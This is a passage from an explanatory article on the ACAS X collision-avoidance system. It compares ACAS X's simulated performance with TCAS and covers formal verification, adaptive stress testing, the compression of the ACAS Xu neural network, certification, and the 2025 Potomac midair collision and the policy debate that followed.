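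The article also states that ACAS X reduced alerts by 40% overall, but its counts show a fall of at most 34%, from 88,474 alerts to 58,549. Leaving out approaches to parallel runways gives a 40% reduction, which may explain the figure.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS on those approaches, issuing 10,363 alerts compared with 7,580 for TCAS, or about 37% more (38% in the article). Aircraft approaching parallel runways fly close together on purpose, but the model used to calculate the table did not include this procedure because it carries little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The table therefore treated the neighbouring aircraft like any other nearby aircraft whose next movements were uncertain.

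The developers' solution was a separate variant, ACAS Xo. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system uses a special table for that aircraft and the ordinary table for all other traffic.

Holland and colleagues reported larger improvements in 2013, after the ninth round of tuning:

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower (0.0148 against 0.0360) |
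| Induced NMACs | 50% fewer |
| Unresolved NMACs | 66% fewer |
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Climb and descend advisories | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthenings | 6% more |

Both figures appear where the text and the summary of results disagree. When two level aircraft approached head-on with 500 feet of vertical separation, TCAS always alerted and the tuned ACAS X never did. The reduction in alerts ranged from 43% around Seattle and Saint Louis to 67% around Portland. Holland and colleagues gave no figure for parallel approaches, which they had assigned to ACAS Xo.

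TCAS's risk ratio in the 2013 study was less than half its value in the 2012 study, so the two studies evidently used different encounters or assumptions. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them. The 2013 study also used a standard model of pilot response for both systems, but real pilots around Boston had rarely behaved as that model assumed.

In 2026, The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that ACAS X reduced nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a mid-air collision by 20%. It gave no source for the figures and did not describe the tests behind them. The reduction in alerts is similar to the 2013 result, but the reduction in risk is about a third as large. The final table may have given up some safety for fewer alerts, or the tests may have differed.

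Test conditions can make a large difference. In Asmar's simulations, where both aircraft carried the same system and both pilots complied, the risk ratio was only 27% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS.

### Coordinating with TCAS

When both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, one should climb while the other descends. Under the TCAS scheme, the aircraft with priority sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message, and the other must choose a compatible advisory. If the aircraft without priority alerts first, the priority aircraft's first advisory must be compatible with that alert.

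Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS Xa kept this scheme because aircraft with TCAS will remain in service long after ACAS X is introduced. The scheme also had a good record, and Asmar knew of no case where it had produced incompatible advisories. It also suited the new method, because engineers could calculate the table for an intruder without a collision-avoidance system and add the coordination costs during lookup.

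Asmar compared several approaches to coordination in about 1.3 million simulated encounters between two aircraft with ACAS X. The risk ratio was 0.053 without coordination, 0.0066 with a basic version of the TCAS scheme and 0.0019 with a refined version. One refinement discouraged the priority aircraft from reversing once the other had started to manoeuvre.

In one alternative, two aircraft could choose opposite advisories without telling each other their choices, but only if they agreed exactly about the situation. With realistic sensor errors, this method had a risk ratio of 0.035. Another alternative used a table that assumed the intruder had ACAS X and would follow it. This reduced risk by 6.5% when the assumption was correct, but increased it by 8% to 25% when the intruder had no collision-avoidance system.

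Asmar also tested what happens when one pilot responds late or, as at Überlingen, does not comply:

| Pilot behaviour | TCAS risk ratio | ACAS X risk ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond normally | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 27% |
| Priority aircraft responds 2 s late | 0.0057 | 0.0049 | 15% |
| Other aircraft responds 2 s late | 0.0053 | 0.0047 | 11% |
| Priority aircraft does not respond | 0.058 | 0.027 | 54% |
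| Other aircraft does not respond | 0.040 | 0.022 | 45% |

ACAS X had its greatest advantage when one pilot did not respond at all. But when both pilots complied, it induced nearly twice as many NMACs as TCAS, the opposite of what Holland and colleagues found. ACAS X still had the lower risk ratio because it left far fewer NMACs unresolved. Asmar suggested that the induced NMACs might need further investigation.

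With ACAS X on one aircraft and TCAS on the other, the risk ratio was 0.0026 when the ACAS X aircraft had priority and 0.0021 when the TCAS aircraft did. Two aircraft with TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.0025, so replacing TCAS with ACAS X on one aircraft either reduced the risk or left it almost unchanged.

### Flight tests

Flight tests checked whether the simulations matched reality. For the first campaign, planned for August 2013, the FAA arranged for a TCAS manufacturer to put the new logic into existing TCAS hardware. The unit kept its old surveillance system, so any difference in performance would come from the logic. The plan had twelve scenarios based on existing and future air traffic procedures, and scripted conflicts in which the system should alert. It also covered coordination with TCAS, encounters with several intruders, and ACAS Xo on approaches to parallel runways.

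According to Katz and colleagues, crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns. The developers used the results to update and validate their simulation tools. They also learned what pilots thought of the alerts and found several performance problems to fix. A few hundred encounters are not enough to measure the risk of a collision, especially when the aircraft have to stay safely apart.

A nine-month operational evaluation then tested ACAS Xa in ordinary, unscripted traffic across the United States. It led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and the algorithms that track other aircraft.

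### Searching for unsafe advice

Simulations and flight tests cannot show that a table is safe everywhere, because even millions of random encounters can miss a rare combination of positions and speeds for which the advice is dangerous. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) noted that such a new approach was bound to be difficult to verify and certify.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used mathematical proof instead. The team included the computer scientist André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University and researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. For each advisory, they calculated where the intruder could be if a pilot who followed the advisory was certain to avoid an NMAC. They made four main assumptions:

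- The system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within five seconds, or three for a strengthened or reversed advisory, and continues to comply until a new advisory replaces it.

The simplest case is a climb advisory that the pilot follows immediately. Let $v$ be the own aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, $v_f$ the higher speed that the advisory requires and $a$ the acceleration. After $t$ seconds, the aircraft has risen relative to the intruder by at least

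$$z(t)=\begin{cases}vt+\tfrac12at^2 & \text{while it is accelerating}\\[2pt] v_ft-\dfrac{(v_f-v)^2}{2a} & \text{after it reaches } v_f\end{cases}$$

Suppose the intruder starts $r$ feet ahead and $h$ feet higher, and the horizontal gap closes at $r_v$ feet per second. The advisory is safe if one of these conditions holds at every moment:

$$|r-r_vt|>500\qquad\text{or}\qquad h<z(t)-100$$

For a climb advisory to be safe, the intruder has to be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. A level aircraft that accelerates at a quarter of g into a climb of 1,500 feet per minute takes about 5.6 seconds to rise 100 feet. Against an intruder flying level at the same height, the advisory is safe only if the intruder is more than 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally. The model also allows for a pilot who responds late and accelerates in the wrong direction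 during the delay.

The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no NMAC can occur under these assumptions if every advisory meets its safety condition. They then checked the advice at the points in the ACAS X table against these conditions. Some parts of the table were provably safe, but in others a pilot who followed the advice could have an NMAC.

In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) reported hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions of ACAS X. Standard simulations and tests had missed these conditions, even though they involved only aircraft flying straight.

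That number overstates the danger. The method rejected any advisory that would become unsafe if the pilot kept following it, even if ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it in time. The method also left out the costs that ACAS X adds during lookup. Hundreds of millions is a small fraction of the more than 28 trillion points in the system's state space, which helps explain why random simulations missed these cases. But pilots can still encounter rare states, so the result is strong evidence that simulation alone was not enough.

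The verification was part of the ACAS X programme, so the team could report unsafe advice to the developers while they were still revising the system. Kouskoulas and colleagues later evaluated the final version, Run 15, with a method that allowed both aircraft to turn and change vertical speed. They calculated the highest and lowest altitudes each aircraft could reach at every moment. An encounter was safe if those ranges stayed far enough apart whenever the aircraft might be close horizontally. The method could handle coordinated advisories and more than two aircraft, but the published evaluation of coordinated advisories covered only some of the system's possible states.

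## The Stanford laboratory's part and the path to approval, 2013–2026

The Markov decision process, the logic table and the first rounds of tuning already existed by 2013, when Kochenderfer joined Stanford's aeronautics faculty and work began on an industry standard for ACAS Xa. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) inherited this work from Lincoln Laboratory and added methods for finding failures in such a system and for fitting a very large table into a small computer.

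SISL studies how to compute good decisions in uncertain situations with many variables, according to *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its main interests are air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and automated driving. The older partnerships continued. The FAA supplied prototypes of ACAS X for testing, and Michael Owen of Lincoln Laboratory co-wrote papers on both the stress tests and the smaller tables. Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center was the lead author on stress testing, so Stanford shares the credit for that work.

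### Searching for the most likely failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer a simulator towards near mid-air collisions, because random simulation can easily miss rare failures.

Finding just any NMAC would be of little use. A pilot can nearly always cause one by swerving into another aircraft at the last moment, and no system could prevent it. The search therefore looks for the most likely path to an NMAC. At each step it chooses how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory, while ACAS X responds as it normally would. The search receives a reward $R$:

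$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability of the pilots' behaviour $x$ in state $s$, taken from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. The distance term provides a measure of the search's progress towards an NMAC before it has found one.

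The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability. Suppose one path to an NMAC has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another has three steps of 0.1 each. Their logarithms total −6.0 and −6.9, so the search ranks the first path higher, as it is 2.5 times as likely.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and Lee and colleagues could not read or set its internal state. They let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator instead. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying them and then try a different continuation. At each such moment, it picks the seed $i$ with the highest value of

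$$\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$\bar r_i$ is the average reward that has followed that seed, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited that moment, and $n_i$ is the number of times it has chosen seed $i$ there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.

Lee and colleagues tested this method against plain random simulation on 100 encounters between two aircraft, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The guided search found more NMACs as the time increased, while random simulation found none.

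In a longer run, the search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These figures are not estimates of risk, because the encounters began in dangerous positions and the search was designed to make them worse. They are useful for identifying kinds of failure. In several NMACs, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. Others involved very fast turns, or a pilot who flew against the advisory before complying.

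One three-aircraft failure pointed to a fault in the design. Aircraft exchange coordination messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then got the same vertical instruction and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and both teams were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side from the same seeds, rewarding the search when one system failed and the other did not. The search covered 2,700 starting positions and found cases in which only ACAS X failed from 10 of them, and cases in which only TCAS failed from 22. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it waits before alerting, which prevents unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft climb or descend very fast. In one, a pilot climbing at more than 80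 feet per second was told to level off too late to comply, whereas TCAS had alerted both aircraft earlier. The simulated sensors had no errors and the pilots always complied after a fixed delay, so the tests provide little evidence about failures caused by sensor noise or by pilots who do not comply.

### A drone's table in 2.4 megabytes

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The table for turns has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Engineers reduced the table from hundreds of gigabytes by a factor of 180 by removing points where the values changed smoothly. This left 120 million states with five values each, which took up more than 2 GB. The table had to be under about 120 MB to fit on existing certified avionics, and certifying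 new hardware is slow and expensive.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the smaller table. The network takes the seven variables and calculates a score for each of the five advisories: no alert, or a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right. The aircraft has to store only the network's parameters, which take up 2.4 MB.

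A network can closely match the table's scores and still give the wrong advice. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10 and no alert at 9, where higher is better. A network that outputs 9.4 and 9.6 is off by 0.6 on each score and wrongly chooses no alert. One that outputs 10.6 and 8.4 has errors of the same size but still advises the turn. Mean squared error, the usual training measure, is the same for both networks.

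Julian and colleagues therefore added a larger penalty when the network scored the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. The network then matched the table's turn advisories in 90–94% of states, up from 72–74% with the usual measure. They could not train the network to name only the best advisory, because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain.

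In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and alerting and slightly worse on one, even though it changed up to a tenth of the turn advisories. Julian and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's smooth output, which removed errors caused by the gaps between the table's grid points.

The network was also harder to verify. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network gives an answer for every combination of inputs, and testing a sample of them cannot rule out a bad answer in between. These networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any given combination of units passing their input on, the network is a set of linear equations that a solver can check exactly, but $n$ units have up to $2^n$ such combinations.

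In 2017 a team that included Julian and Kochenderfer published Reluplex, a solver that considers these combinations only when necessary, and tested it on ACAS Xu networks. The solver might be used to prove, for example, that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Katz and colleagues describe the compressed tables as one of the first applications of neural network verification and a catalyst for the field.

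The networks were research prototypes. The ACAS Xa standard uses tables instead, and its vertical tables are small enough for ordinary compression. Adaptive stress testing is a tool for developers and does not run on the aircraft either. Researchers have since applied it to flight management systems, automated driving and large language models. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer said that validating language models was a major focus of SISL's research. He also cautioned that simulation can only help build a case for safety, because nobody can guarantee that the simulated world is complete.

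### A standard without a product

RTCA, the US body through which manufacturers, regulators, pilots and airlines agree on avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Its standard for TCAS gives the logic in pseudocode, which manufacturers have to translate into a working program. The ACAS X standard gives the logic in the programming language Julia, so a computer can run it as written.

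The results presented to RTCA help explain why published figures for the system's safety differ so much. Lee and colleagues give three comparisons of the same late version of ACAS Xa with TCAS II:

| Simulated encounters | NMAC probability with TCAS II | Reduction with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 0.044% | 17% |
| 6.0 million | 0.022% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 54% |

The largest reduction came from encounters that were about a hundred times as dangerous as the others. The choice of encounters could therefore account for much of the gap between the 59% reduction reported in 2013 and the 20% that The Air Current quoted in 2026. The 20% comes from FAA safety studies, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

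The FAA issued its technical standard order for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo, the variant for closely spaced approaches, in 2020. The order sets the performance a unit must achieve, but a manufacturer still has to obtain approval for its unit and for installing it on each type of aircraft. In 2022 the FAA stopped accepting new TCAS designs, though manufacturers may keep making existing ones indefinitely.

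Europe's aviation regulator was slower and did not recognise ACAS Xa until March 2025. Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system that their customers could not use in Europe. Even after the regulator recognised it, no rule required airlines to switch. The Air Current reported in March 2026 that the FAA had yet to certify a commercial unit. That month the FAA issued its orders for ACAS Xu, while the standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, was still unfinished.

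### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet carried TCAS II, and the helicopter had no collision-avoidance system.

TCAS worked as designed. Nineteen seconds before the collision, it issued a traffic advisory (TA), "Traffic, traffic", which did not tell the crew where to look. They were busy with a circling approach to land and had been trained not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. The flight recorders indicate that they saw the helicopter about one second before impact. TCAS did not issue a resolution advisory (RA) because it blocks RAs below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending.

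When the designers set that cut-off, transponders could not report whether an aircraft was on the ground. Without the cut-off, aircraft waiting to take off would have set off RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders do report it, but nobody changed the cut-off, and ACAS Xa has the same one. According to The Air Current, the reason was consistency for crews who had trained on TCAS.

For the investigation, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times with each of several systems, varying the surveillance errors:

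| System | Result compared with TCAS II as it is |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, current cut-off | TA about 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| TCAS II on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 feet | NMAC risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 feet | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
| Draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II on the jet | NMAC risk more than 50% lower |

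Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would thus have warned the jet's crew somewhat earlier but still given them no instruction. Most of the improvement came from lowering the cut-off, which would have helped even with the old logic. The new logic then removed much of the remaining risk.

These figures are probably optimistic because the simulated pilots always obeyed an RA within five seconds. According to FAA figures cited by The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with RAs to climb and 70% with RAs to descend, and compliance is much lower near the ground.

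The NTSB also simulated a simpler aid, a cockpit display that uses ADS-B In and announces where the traffic is. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed it from radar. The jet's crew would have heard alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, both earlier than the TA from ACAS Xa. But such a display does not tell pilots how to avoid the other aircraft.

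### What to require, and in what order

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS, both new and existing. It also asked the FAA to:

- study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue TAs and RAs at lower heights, and require the change if so;
- require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airport airspace, known as Class B, once RTCA publishes the standard;
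- require ADS-B In, with a display and audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position.

Experts at the NTSB's hearing generally agreed that ACAS Xa may be better than TCAS at recognising a real threat near an airport. Lowering the cut-off would still be difficult. An aircraft close to the ground may not be able to climb or descend quickly enough to follow an RA, and its crew is already busy taking off or landing. Airlines would also have to train pilots for different cut-offs on different aircraft. Any change would require a long revision of the standard, which could further delay the first products.

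ACAS Xr handles low flight differently. One of its modes treats the ground as another intruder, and it can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The draft used in the simulations stopped alerting below 200 feet, and Lincoln Laboratory found that lowering the limit to 100 feet would make it much more effective in this encounter.

Cost is the other objection. ACAS X costs at least ten times as much as equipment that only displays traffic or warns of it, according to The Air Current. Pilots must obey an RA, so the equipment that issues it has to meet a stricter and more expensive certification standard.

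By early 2026 Congress had two bills that dealt with these questions differently. The Senate's ROTOR Act would have required ADS-B In on nearly all civil and military aircraft that must broadcast their position, but it asked the FAA only for a plan to introduce ACAS X. The bill failed in the House by one vote on 24 February.

The House's ALERT Act would have required only the capability to receive ADS-B In, on fewer types of aircraft and no military ones. It went further on ACAS X by partly adopting the NTSB's recommendation to require the system and ordering a study of lower cut-offs. Senators criticised the bill as too vague about ADS-B In.

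Fabrice Kunzi, president of the avionics manufacturer Avidyne and an adviser to the victims' families, supported ACAS X but favoured starting with ADS-B In. He pointed out that ACAS X depends on ADS-B In, which few airliners have. Requiring ADS-B In first, as the ROTOR Act proposed, could have allowed a more gradual introduction of ACAS X.
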